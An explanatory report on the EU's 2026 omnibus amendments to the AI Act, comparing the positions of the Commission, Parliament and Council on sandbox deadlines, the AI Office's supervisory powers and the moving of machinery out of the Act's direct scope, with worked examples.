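The postponement was probably made because many governments could not meet the old date, though the Council's recital on sandboxes does not give a reason. A country needs a working authority before it can supervise companies' tests, and the Commission's detailed rules were still unfinished in March.

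A late sandbox is less useful, though. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027, the same day the Council chose as the deadline for the sandboxes. Unless its country was ahead of schedule, the start-up with the hiring program could not have entered a sandbox before the day its program had to comply. The original Act had the same flaw, since both dates fell on 2 August 2026. Parliament's position, which delayed the high-risk rules but kept the sandbox deadline, would have corrected this by giving companies sixteen months to test, but only in countries that met the deadline.

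The agreed deadline for national test environments is 2 August 2027, a year later than the original and four months earlier than the Council proposed. That gives makers of stand-alone AI systems four months to use them before their rules start, which is short for a project that begins with an application and a negotiated plan. Makers of AI for products such as lifts and medical devices have a full year.

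### The EU-level sandbox and priority for smaller firms

All three institutions wanted to let the AI Office open a sandbox of its own for the AI systems that it supervises. They differed on details:

| Point | Commission | Parliament | Council | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to the EU-level sandbox | Small and medium-sized companies | The same; small mid-caps only in the recital | Both groups | Both groups |
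| Data protection authorities in the EU-level sandbox | No specific rule | AI Office must involve them | No specific rule | General rule for sandboxes |
| National authorities' support for joint sandboxes | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

Parliament promised small mid-caps priority access in its recital, but its article mentioned only small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. The AI Office could therefore have relied on the article to refuse priority to a company with 600 employees, even if the company pointed to the recital. The agreement uses the Council's article, which names both groups.

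The smallest applicants lose some of their advantage, because start-ups now share priority with companies of up to 749 employees. Priority may also be of little use, since under every version of the text the AI Office "may" open a sandbox but does not have to.

The Council worried more about overlap with national sandboxes, so it added that the EU-level sandbox does not affect governments' right to run their own for the systems they supervise. The agreement keeps this addition.

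Parliament wanted data protection authorities involved whenever a project in the EU-level sandbox used personal data. The negotiators deleted that paragraph, but Parliament probably got what it wanted through other provisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires national authorities to involve data protection authorities in sandbox projects that use personal data. Under a sentence from the Council's mandate, references to national authorities also include the AI Office "where relevant".

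### Tests outside a sandbox

Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. The original Act allowed this for stand-alone systems, and all three institutions extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts.

For cars, aircraft and other products in Section B, the Commission proposed voluntary testing agreements between itself and governments. Parliament accepted the idea but asked for "sufficient safeguards". The Council preferred to let each government decide whether to allow such tests and write its own detailed rules, within limits set by the AI Act.

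The final law follows the Council's position. A government that wants to let a carmaker test an AI braking system on public roads must first adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission. The carmaker must then agree on a test plan with the responsible authority.

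## Which systems the AI Office would supervise

The Commission wanted to move part of the AI Act's enforcement from national authorities to its own AI Office. The Office would become the only supervisor of chatbots and other systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. Parliament and the Council both accepted a stronger AI Office, but only the Council made it the sole supervisor, and for fewer companies and systems than the Commission had proposed.

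### Who supervises AI under the original Act

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, supervise most AI systems. The Act gives some fields to specialised bodies. The national financial supervisor handles high-risk systems that banks and insurers use directly for their financial services. Each country must choose its data protection authority or an equally independent body to supervise systems used by police, border control and courts.

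Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. A model and a system built on it can therefore have different supervisors. For example, if a small firm builds a hiring program on a model it licenses from OpenAI, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's model and a national authority supervises the hiring program.

Article 75 covers AI systems based on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider. The original text gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" these systems but left open whether national authorities could still act against them.

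### The Commission's change and the two mandates

The Commission's new Article 75 made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems, except for AI related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It also gave the Office exclusive competence for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, these are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated.

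The four-column table shows how the texts differed for systems built on the provider's own model:

| Point | Commission | Parliament | Council | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI Office | Sole supervisor | Has powers, but not exclusive ones | Sole supervisor | Sole supervisor |
| Who must have developed model and system | The same provider | The same provider or group | The same provider or undertaking | As in the Council's text |
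| Exceptions besides products in Annex I | None | Critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure; courts; systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions | The Council's list, narrower for financial institutions |
| Deployers | No separate rule | No separate rule | Only those in the provider's own undertaking | As in the Council's text |
| Investigations and fines | Commission to set the rules later | The same | Main rules in the law itself | Main rules in the law itself |
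| Resources | No rule | Adequate resources and permanent expert staff | No rule | Adequate resources |

Every version left AI used by the EU's own institutions to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

All three institutions broadly supported centralising oversight, and the law firm A&O Shearman wrote that they agreed on it. But Parliament replaced "exclusively competent" with "have powers to supervise and enforce", which is close to the original Act. Under that wording, national authorities could have argued that they kept their own powers over the same systems.

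### Provider, undertaking or group

Large technology companies often divide their work among subsidiaries, so one might train a model and another might sell the chatbot built on it. Under the Commission's text, a lawyer could have argued that these were two providers and that the AI Office had no authority to supervise the chatbot. A company could have chosen its supervisor by changing its internal structure.

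Both mandates closed this gap. The Council referred to providers that belong to the same "undertaking". In EU competition law, this term covers a parent company and the subsidiaries whose conduct it decides, even if they are legally separate. Parliament referred to a "group of undertakings", which in EU data protection law means a controlling company and the companies it controls.

The two terms lead to the same result for a wholly owned subsidiary. They might differ for a chatbot company that is 60% owned by the model's developer but makes its own commercial decisions. Such a company probably belongs to the developer's group, but it may not be part of the same undertaking. The Council's term therefore gives the AI Office slightly less reach and may require it to examine who really makes a company's decisions before it can investigate.

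### A chatbot used by a bank and a police force

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model. It sells one edition to a bank for assessing loan applications and another to a police force for judging how reliable evidence is. Both uses are high-risk under Annex III.

| Text | The company | The bank | The police force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act | AI Office; role of national authorities unclear | Financial supervisor | Data protection authority or similar body |
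| Commission | AI Office alone | AI Office alone, if read literally | AI Office alone, if read literally |
| Parliament | AI Office, probably alongside national authorities | Financial supervisor, and possibly the AI Office | Data protection authority or similar body, and possibly the AI Office |
| Council | AI Office alone | Financial supervisor | Data protection authority or similar body |

The Commission's text made the AI Office responsible for "that system" without distinguishing the company that sells it from the organisations that use it. Taken literally, this wording would have required officials in Brussels to check whether a police station had assigned a trained person to oversee its chatbot.

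Parliament's text had the same ambiguity, but the consequences were less serious because the AI Office's powers were not exclusive. If the bank ignored the company's instructions and rejected applicants unfairly, the financial supervisor could act, and the AI Office probably could too. But the bank might then face two investigations into the same facts, and Parliament's text had no rule for deciding which authority went first.

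Under the Council's position, which is the clearest, the AI Office would supervise the company, including how it tested the chatbot and wrote the instructions. National authorities would supervise how the bank and the police force use the chatbot, because both are deployers outside the company's undertaking.

#### The Council's exception for police and banks

In this example, the bank and the police force stay under national supervision because of the rule on deployers. The Council's exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions does not apply, since it covers only systems that these bodies *provide*.

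That exception will rarely matter. The AI Office has authority only where the same undertaking developed both the model and the system, so a police force would need the exception only if it had developed its own general-purpose model. A large bank might develop one, but most banks build on other companies' models, and those systems stay under national supervision anyway.

The exceptions for courts and critical infrastructure depend instead on what a system is for. If the company sells a third edition that helps judges research the law, national authorities supervise the company itself for that edition. The AI Office remains responsible for the police edition, although police work is at least as sensitive. The company could have one supervisor for its police edition and up to 27 for its court edition, even if both run on the same model.

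SCL reported the exceptions in March, before the Council revised its mandate. The presidency's notes from January and March do not mention the rule on deployers, so the rule may be a later addition.

### AI inside very large platforms

All three institutions wanted the AI Office to supervise AI built into very large platforms and search engines, regardless of who developed the model. If a job site with 50 million EU users, designated by the Commission as a very large platform, built an outside supplier's hiring program into its service, the AI Office would supervise that program. If the supplier also sold the program to a bank, a national authority would probably supervise that version. None of the texts explains what happens if the two authorities reach different conclusions about the same software.

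The Commission wanted to bring together the enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. It already supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks of their services and submit to independent audits. Grok is part of X, one of these platforms, so a failure of its filters can concern both the Digital Services Act, which covers the spread of harmful images on X, and the AI Act, which covers the system that makes them.

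According to a recital, the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audits under the Digital Services Act are the "first point of entry" for examining its AI. The officials who enforce that act may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether a system is banned. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. The AI Office and those officials must coordinate so that they do not punish a company twice for the same conduct.

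This arrangement avoids some duplicate work, but the two laws set different requirements. A platform may have reduced the overall risk from fake images enough to satisfy the Digital Services Act, while its image generator still lacks the safeguards that the AI Act requires. The AI Office could miss this if it relied too heavily on the platform's own risk assessment.

#### Parliament's fallback for inactive cases

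Parliament added a fallback from the Digital Services Act. If the Commission had not opened proceedings for an infringement, the authority in the country of the platform's main EU establishment could act. X's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so under Parliament's text the Irish authority could have opened a case on Grok if the AI Office had not.

The Council proposed no such fallback. It justified central supervision by citing the platforms' reach and potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". That is a good reason to let the AI Office act first, but less clearly a reason to prevent others from acting if it doesn't.

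### Investigations, inspections and fines

Parliament accepted the Commission's plan to settle the AI Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act. The Council instead wrote its own rules and left some procedural details to an implementing act. In its January note, the Council said it had modelled these rules on the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act (which regulates the largest digital companies) and the EU's general rules on market surveillance.

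The Commission adopts implementing acts, which national experts can sometimes block but Parliament cannot. Under the Commission's plan, the supervisor would therefore largely have written the rules for its own investigations. It is surprising that Parliament did not object to this.

Under the Council's text, an investigation of the chatbot company could go as follows:

1. The AI Office asks for information. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct. If the Office asks by formal decision, the company has to reply.
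2. The Office can order the company to give it access to the chatbot, explain how it works and keep relevant data.
3. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation and must notify the company.
4. Its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff.
5. The Office sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, such as better filters, which the Office can make binding.
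6. If the Office still finds a breach, it can order the company to correct it and impose a fine.

The Office can use its powers to gather information before it opens a formal investigation. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, the maximum would be €500,000 a day.

#### Conditions on inspections

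The Council required the AI Office to inform the national authority in good time before an inspection. If the company obstructed the inspectors, the national authority would have to help, if necessary by calling the police.

In countries that require a judge's permission to search business premises, the Office would have to apply for it, and the judge would check that the planned measures were neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge could ask why the Office suspected a breach and how serious the suspected breach was, but could not demand the Commission's case file or decide whether the inspection was necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice could review whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

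EU competition law limits national judges in much the same way. Without these limits, if a company had offices in several countries, judges in one might allow an inspection while judges in another refused it, under the same EU decision. The limits take away some of the company's protection, because its local court cannot stop an unnecessary search and the Court of Justice will usually rule after the inspectors have left.

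The Council also protected journalists' material and confidential communication with lawyers. In the presidency's third draft, it added that a national authority must assist the AI Office whenever the Office needs access to public bodies' data or AI systems.

### Why governments wanted exceptions

In its recital, the Council mainly argues that national authorities should remain responsible where a sector already has its own supervision. In banking, the best example, financial supervisors already examine how a bank makes decisions and controls its risks, and banks can meet some of the AI Act's duties by following financial rules. A second supervisor would check much of the same work with less knowledge of banking.

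Ireland's comments on the February draft, collected by the Council of the EU with those of other governments, show that such an exception is hard to define. Ireland said the AI Act needed its own definition of a financial institution and suggested listing the financial laws that apply, as Annex I does for product laws. Without a definition, a payment company with its own chatbot could not be sure whether it would answer to the AI Office or to its usual supervisor.

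Police work raises a different concern, because an AI Office official who examines a police chatbot may see evidence from open cases. The Office is also a department of the Commission, whereas EU data protection law requires an independent authority to supervise how the police use personal data. Governments that wanted to keep control over their police therefore had a good argument based on independence.

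Both mandates left supervision of AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, to national authorities. A faulty system can endanger a country's power supply, and the officials responsible for that supply know the network and its weak points.

#### The case for central supervision

The case for the AI Office is strongest when a problem comes from the model. Suppose the loan edition of the chatbot rates applicants with foreign names lower because of a bias in the model. The AI Office already supervises the model and can demand documents about it. A national authority would see only the loan edition and might have to ask the AI Office for information about the model.

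A central supervisor can also order one correction for the whole EU. If 27 authorities investigated the same chatbot, the company might receive conflicting orders, and people in countries whose authorities were weak or not fully set up would have less protection.

These arguments support central supervision of the company that develops the chatbot, but they have little bearing on how a bank or a police force uses it. A local supervisor can more easily check whether a loan officer reads the chatbot's warnings or simply accepts its rating. The Council's division between providers and most deployers fits this difference better than the Commission's text or Parliament's.

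The weak point of dividing supervision between the AI Office and financial supervisors is that the cause of a mistake is not always clear at first. If a bank rejects an applicant unfairly, the fault may lie in the model, the provider's instructions or the bank's own procedures, and the two supervisors then have to share what they know. The Council's text would require providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office to report serious incidents to the Office, which would have to inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the bank is in another country, that country's authority would not automatically receive the report.

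### Staff and money

Of the three institutions, only Parliament asked for more resources for the AI Office. Its article required adequate funding, technical resources, infrastructure and staff, including enough permanent employees with expert knowledge of AI. The European Artificial Intelligence Board would assess what the Office needed.

Parliament's request for more AI Office staff was reasonable, because exclusive powers are of little use to an authority that cannot investigate. If one national authority is too busy to look into a company, another may do so, but no other authority can step in when the AI Office has sole competence and no free staff. Parliament made the request, although the Council's text depended more on the extra staff.

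Neither the article nor the recital could provide any money, since Parliament and the Council decide on the EU's budget in a separate procedure. The Council allowed the AI Office to recover the costs of supervision from companies that break the rules, but the Office can do so only after it has found a breach.

### The agreed text

The agreement follows the Council on most points. The AI Office is the sole supervisor of the systems in its field. The provider of such a system must also provide the model, or belong to the same undertaking as the model's provider. National authorities still supervise most deployers. In the example, the AI Office supervises the chatbot company, the financial supervisor oversees the bank, and the data protection authority or a similar body oversees the police force.

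The negotiators narrowed the exception for financial institutions to systems that fall under Article 74(6), the existing rule on high-risk AI used directly for financial services. If a bank develops its own model and builds both a loan program and a hiring program on it, the financial supervisor oversees the loan program and the AI Office oversees the hiring program. This gives Ireland a clearer boundary, though not the separate definition it had asked for.

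Parliament secured an article requiring adequate resources for the AI Office. The negotiators moved the details on permanent expert staff to a recital and dropped the Board's assessment. They also deleted the fallback for platforms and the duty to coordinate with data protection authorities. The Office must still consult other authorities "where appropriate". These can include data protection authorities, but the wording leaves more to the Office's judgement.

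#### Stronger powers over companies

The agreement keeps the investigative powers in the Council's text and adds the power to seal premises and records during an inspection. It deletes that text's explicit protection for lawyers' communications and journalists' material, but companies can still rely on the general protection that EU law gives to communication with independent lawyers.

Fines also came to cover more kinds of breach. The AI Office may fine a company it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, even one for which the general rules set no EU-wide maximum. The chatbot company could therefore face such a fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy.

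Some of the drafting was unfinished. The table of 8 May still refers to measures in Article 75b, although the negotiators had deleted that article and moved its contents elsewhere.

#### When a national authority suspects a breach

The most important addition lets a national authority ask the AI Office to examine a case if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken. Within four months, the Office must announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. This partly addresses Parliament's concern that the Office might be inactive.

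This is weaker than Parliament's fallback, because the national authority cannot take over the case if the Office refuses. But it covers chatbots as well as platforms, and any national authority can use it, not only the one where the company is based.

The AI Office's exclusive competence has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The high-risk rules start later, so for now the Office mainly enforces the bans and the transparency duties. Suppose someone in Poland complains that a chatbot still makes fake nudes from people's photographs. If the chatbot's provider also developed the underlying model, the new Polish authority cannot order the provider to stop. It can refer the case to the AI Office, but may have to wait four months to learn whether the Office will act.

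## AI inside products that already have their own safety laws

National authorities will keep supervising AI in machines, medical devices and other products with their own EU safety laws, even where the AI Office supervises the same company's chatbot. Parliament also wanted to take these products out of most of the AI Act, so that the product laws would set the rules for their AI. The Council refused. The dispute blocked a deal in April, and the negotiators settled it on 7 May by making that change only for products under the Machinery Regulation.

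### What a move from Section A to Section B changes

Before the omnibus, Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies directly, listed twelve laws. They cover machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and diagnostic tests.

Under Article 2(2), almost none of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, which mostly covers transport. Their manufacturers have duties only once the Commission writes them into the sector's rules. For aircraft, the Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, so it can adapt them, and it has no deadline.

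A move to Section B therefore does not permanently abolish the requirements. How much protection people lose depends on how soon the Commission acts and how closely it follows the AI Act.

In its mandate, Parliament moved all twelve laws from one list to the other. According to A&O Shearman, it also wrote AI Act requirements into many of the product laws. In its March mandate, the Council left both lists unchanged and told the Commission to publish guidelines on how companies can combine the two sets of rules.

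### A factory press and a stroke detector

A factory press might have a camera above it and software, trained on pictures of hands, that stops the press when a worker reaches into the danger zone. That function makes the software a safety component. If it is also one of the machine-learning safety components that a notified body must check under the Machinery Regulation, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

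Under the Council's March mandate, the maker would have to comply with both laws. The Machinery Regulation requires a safe press. The AI Act adds duties concerning the software, such as checking that the training pictures include gloved hands and different skin tones, keeping logs, and measuring how often the camera misses a hand. The notified body would check the AI requirements as part of its ordinary machinery assessment, and the national machinery authority would enforce both laws after the sale.

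As a deployer, the factory would also have to assign a trained person to oversee the system. As an employer, it would have to tell the workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

Under Parliament's mandate, the maker would have to comply only with the Machinery Regulation. The same kind of notified body would check the press and the same authority would enforce the rules, but neither would apply the AI Act's requirements until they became part of machinery law. The maker would still have to show that the press is safe, and a press whose camera misses gloved hands would probably fail that test. The factory would no longer have a deployer's duties under the AI Act.

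A program that marks possible strokes on brain scans is itself a medical device, and most such programs need a notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation. The two mandates would treat it in the same way as the press:

| Question | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the press software | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
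| Rules for the stroke program | AI Act and Medical Device Regulation | Medical Device Regulation |
| Check before sale | Notified body, under both laws | Notified body, under the product law |
| AI Act duties of the factory or hospital | Trained oversight, monitoring, keeping logs | None |

### Three linked differences

#### What counts as a safety function

AI software in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component, so a narrower definition of safety leaves more software outside the high-risk rules. Parliament added a rule that features used purely for convenience, automation or optimisation have no safety function unless their failure creates a real safety risk. The Council's March mandate had no such rule.

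The maker of the press might add software that varies the machine's speed to save electricity. Under Parliament's text, the software would be a safety component if a fault could make the press close early, but not if a fault would only waste power.

A&O Shearman thought this provision could narrow the high-risk category. The effect would probably be small, because the original definition already covered only components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The provision would mainly help companies that had treated every AI feature in a regulated product as high-risk out of caution.

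#### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act sets EU cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements, which include connected machines and software. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be secure. Where the two laws overlap, Parliament wanted a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act to count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Council had no equivalent provision.

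The Council could easily concede this point because Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already contains the rule. The final law repeats the rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it more visible, and a recital explains that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same. A company still has to prove separately that its system is accurate and robust, which Article 15 also requires. The rule does not apply to the stroke program, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

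#### Applications by notified bodies

A notified body that checks lifts or medical devices needs a designation under the relevant product law. To check high-risk AI as well, it needs a designation under the AI Act. The Commission proposed letting such a body seek both through one application and one assessment. The Council kept this procedure and Parliament deleted it.

Parliament probably deleted the procedure because of its position on Annex I. The procedure was for bodies working under Section A laws, and Parliament had left no laws in Section A. A&O Shearman therefore expected the procedure's fate to depend on the larger dispute.

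### The case for moving the product laws

Manufacturers complained mainly about double regulation. A company that makes industrial presses, for example, already assesses their hazards, keeps a technical file and monitors quality in production. The AI Act requires all of this again, in different terms and with a focus on AI.

The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimated in *AI omnibus*, its statement of 7 May 2026, that the machinery exemption would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. The estimate comes from a group that wanted the exemption. For these products, the AI Act made the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so it never required the "double conformity assessment" that DIGITALEUROPE said manufacturers would no longer face.

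The Act also lets companies cover AI risks in their existing documents, risk management and quality systems. Yet the Cypriot presidency, which opposed the full move, admitted in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) that companies were not relying on these provisions because they did not know how the provisions would work in practice. The duplication was therefore a real problem for manufacturers, though much of it came from uncertainty rather than the requirements themselves.

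A second argument concerns the AI Act's requirement that providers consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. This requirement makes sense for a program that ranks job applicants, but for a machine press it mostly produces paperwork. The presidency itself gave machinery as an example of a product for which many fundamental rights may not matter.

Medical device companies wanted the same relief as machine makers. DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a missed opportunity for them and pointed out that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized firms and scale-ups. The Commission had given them some support in December 2025, when it proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate bill to revise the medical device laws.

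### The case against

No government in the Council supported the full move, as the presidency noted at a working group meeting on 1 April and governments' written comments confirmed. The Council objected that medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". It also expected supervision to differ between sectors and legal certainty to decrease.

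The problem of uneven rules is clearest for a company that sells to several industries. Suppose it adapts its hand-detecting camera for lifts and toys as well as presses. Under Section A, one set of AI requirements applies to all three products. Under Section B, the Commission might write strict rules for presses in 2028, milder ones for lifts in 2030 and none for toys. The company would then have more legal texts to follow than before.

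The presidency also warned that the move would further delay the harmonised standards, because new standards for each sector would have to wait for that sector's rules.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors, which represents national medical associations, asked for medical devices to stay under the AI Act, A&O Shearman reported. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence and risk management, but the AI Act deals more directly with gaps and bias in training data. For example, if developers trained the stroke program mostly on scans of older men, it may miss strokes in young women, and a good average result in a clinical study can hide this.

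Trade unions worried about people who work next to machines. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, had warned from the start about changes to the rules for machinery and protective equipment and about a weaker definition of safety components. It wrote that the machinery move was "not a technical adjustment."

The consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the exemption, fearing that machines whose failure could injure people would escape AI supervision (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The concern extends beyond factories because the Machinery Regulation also covers consumer products such as robot lawnmowers.

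These objections are stronger against Parliament's mandate than against a move limited to machinery. The main risk from a press is physical injury to its operator, which machinery law has long dealt with. The stroke program can treat groups of patients unequally without anyone noticing, so the AI Act's data requirements add more protection there.

### The Council's offer of April

By 17 April, the negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the omnibus. The presidency then asked the ambassadors, who were to meet on 22 April, for room to negotiate on the five remaining topics. It presented a compromise text on the ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, and asked whether governments could accept a shorter extension for marking AI-generated content, an earlier deadline for national sandboxes, and an AI Office without exclusive powers.

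The fifth topic was Annex I. The presidency offered Parliament a package with five parts:

1. The Commission could limit specific AI Act requirements by implementing acts where a product law already gave equivalent protection.
2. The Commission would have to publish its guidelines on combining procedures by 1 August 2027.
3. A new definition would reduce the number of AI systems that count as safety components.
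4. Providers would not have to identify risks that their system manifestly does not pose.
5. Manufacturers would keep the choice of assessment procedure that their product law gives them.

With the first part, the presidency tried to remove duplicate requirements one by one instead of moving whole laws. For example, if the law on lifts already required logs as good as those under the AI Act, the Commission could exempt lift makers from the AI Act's logging requirement and leave its data requirements in force. This addressed the complaint about duplicate work more precisely than Parliament's plan did. But manufacturers would have to wait for the Commission to compare the laws and could not know in advance what it would find.

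The presidency also asked governments how much further they would go if Parliament rejected the package:

| Option | Addition to the package |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | A request for standards that connect the AI Act with the product laws |
| C | A clarification that radio interference and similar risks do not make AI high-risk |
| D | The same clarification, and a transfer of some laws to Section B, "for example the Machinery Regulation" |

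The eventual solution was already in writing almost three weeks before the deal. The first three options would have left all twelve laws in Section A, so only Option D gave Parliament part of what it had asked for.

### From failure in April to the deal in May

The second trilogue began on 28 April and ended the next morning without a deal after 12 hours of talks, as Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported. Parliament and the Council already agreed on delaying the high-risk rules. Conventus Law explained that they were divided over how the AI Act fits with product safety law.

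The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), citing a report in Politico, named machinery and medical devices as the main sticking point. It also reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, disagreed with his coalition partner, so the government of the EU's largest machinery producer was itself divided. *Trilogue postponed* (2026), from the news service Table.Briefings, named the details of the ban on nudifier apps as a second point of contention.

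Each side blamed the other for the failure. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) quotes a Cypriot official as saying that "it was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament". Table.Briefings reported that Parliament criticised the Council for being unwilling to compromise. The Council had offered several concessions, but most were alternatives to the move Parliament wanted.

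Both sides had reason to resume talks quickly. Without an agreement, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would start on 2 August, even though the dispute about products did not concern those systems. In *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected the next meeting in about two weeks, but it took place after one week.

That meeting took nine hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), and ended in the early hours of 7 May. Machinery moved to Section B and the other eleven laws stayed where they were. The rest of the compromise follows the April package closely:

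| Point | Council's offer in April | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Laws moved to Section B | None, or some under Option D | Machinery Regulation |
| Limits on duplicate requirements | Implementing acts, for Articles 9 to 15 | Delegated acts, for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 |
| Guidelines on combining procedures | By 1 August 2027 | By 1 August 2027 |
| Safety component | New definition | New definition and further rules in Article 6 |
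| Risks that a system manifestly does not pose | Providers need not identify them | No such rule |
| Choice of assessment procedure | Manufacturers keep it | Manufacturers keep it |
| Radio interference | Clarification under Options C and D | Clarification |
| Standards connecting the laws | Request under Option B | Request |

Parliament therefore got its way on one of the twelve laws and got every addition that the presidency had listed as optional. The result is much closer to the Council's position for lift and toy makers, but it follows Parliament's position for machine makers.

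### The exemption for machinery

The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to the machine press. But machinery gets stricter treatment than other products in Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own rules start for other embedded systems.

The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. This standard is stricter than the one for aircraft.

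This answers much of the criticism from unions and consumers, as long as the Commission is on time. If it is late, the press will only have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, because the AI Act's requirements will not apply in the meantime. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's text, or four if either asks for an extension, so the Commission needs to finish well before the summer of 2028.

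The Commission has to copy the duties of makers but not those of deployers, so the AI Act will no longer require the factory to appoint a trained overseer or tell workers' representatives about the camera. General workplace safety law still obliges employers to provide safe equipment and training, but it was not written with AI in mind. A hospital that uses the stroke program keeps its deployer duties, because medical devices stayed in Section A.

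#### Standards for machine makers

Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist for AI in machinery, an AI system that follows those of the AI Act will count as meeting the new machinery requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers that they must carry out risk assessments even before such standards appear. It also advised them to use current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability.

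The exemption could therefore change the paperwork more than the engineering. The maker of the press will probably test its camera against the same standard a lift maker uses, but it will follow only one law and use one set of terms in its documents.

The move could also mean that some manufacturers lose the AI Act's exemption for types and models already on the market. EU product law normally requires each unit to meet the rules in force when the company first sells it. Unless the Commission adds a similar exemption, presses built after August 2028 may have to meet the new machinery requirements even if the model is years old.

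### Limiting duplicate duties for other products

For the eleven laws still in Section A, the agreement created a modified version of the mechanism that the presidency had proposed in April. The Commission may limit an AI Act requirement only if the product law provides equivalent or higher protection on the same point and the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

If the Medical Device Regulation's rules on quality management were as strict as Article 17 of the AI Act, the Commission could let the maker of the stroke program follow only the medical rules for quality management. It could not remove the AI Act's data requirements on the same ground unless medical law protected patients from biased data equally well.

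#### Delegated acts, not implementing acts

Accounts of the deal differ on the legal form of these limits. The Council of the EU still describes them as implementing acts in its timeline, which it last reviewed on 29 June 2026. The negotiating table of 8 May refers to delegated acts, and so does the final law. (The timeline also gives the Council's original deadline for national sandboxes instead of the agreed one, so it is not a safe guide to the details.)

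The choice between an implementing act and a delegated act determines who can stop the Commission. Parliament cannot block an implementing act. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. Parliament lost most of the argument about Annex I, but it gained the right to object to each later exemption.

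The negotiators also widened the power. The April text covered only the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The agreement adds Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management, corrective action and the duties of importers and distributors. The mechanism does not cover deployers' duties in Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to excuse the hospital from overseeing the stroke program.

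Köver reported that BEUC saw the mechanism as a back door for further deregulation, because the Commission could exempt more AI systems without a new law. The two conditions and the right to object make that harder than the criticism suggests. But "equivalent" protection is a matter of judgement. If the Commission reads a product law generously, it could treat a general duty to make a toy safe as equivalent to a detailed AI requirement, and Parliament would have only a few months to object.

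The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules start. If it waits until then and Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, toy and lift makers may not know their final duties until early 2028.

### The new definition of a safety component

Under the agreement, as under the old definition, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The new wording specifies that a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

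Article 6 then adds three rules:

- AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component all the same.
- A product does not meet the condition of needing an outside check if it needs one solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

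A camera that stops lift doors from closing on people remains a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Software that distributes passengers among several lifts to shorten waiting times is not one, unless a fault could hurt someone. If a fault could only wear out the motor, the software is probably still excluded, because the new exclusion makes an exception only for dangers to health and safety, while the old definition mentions danger to property.

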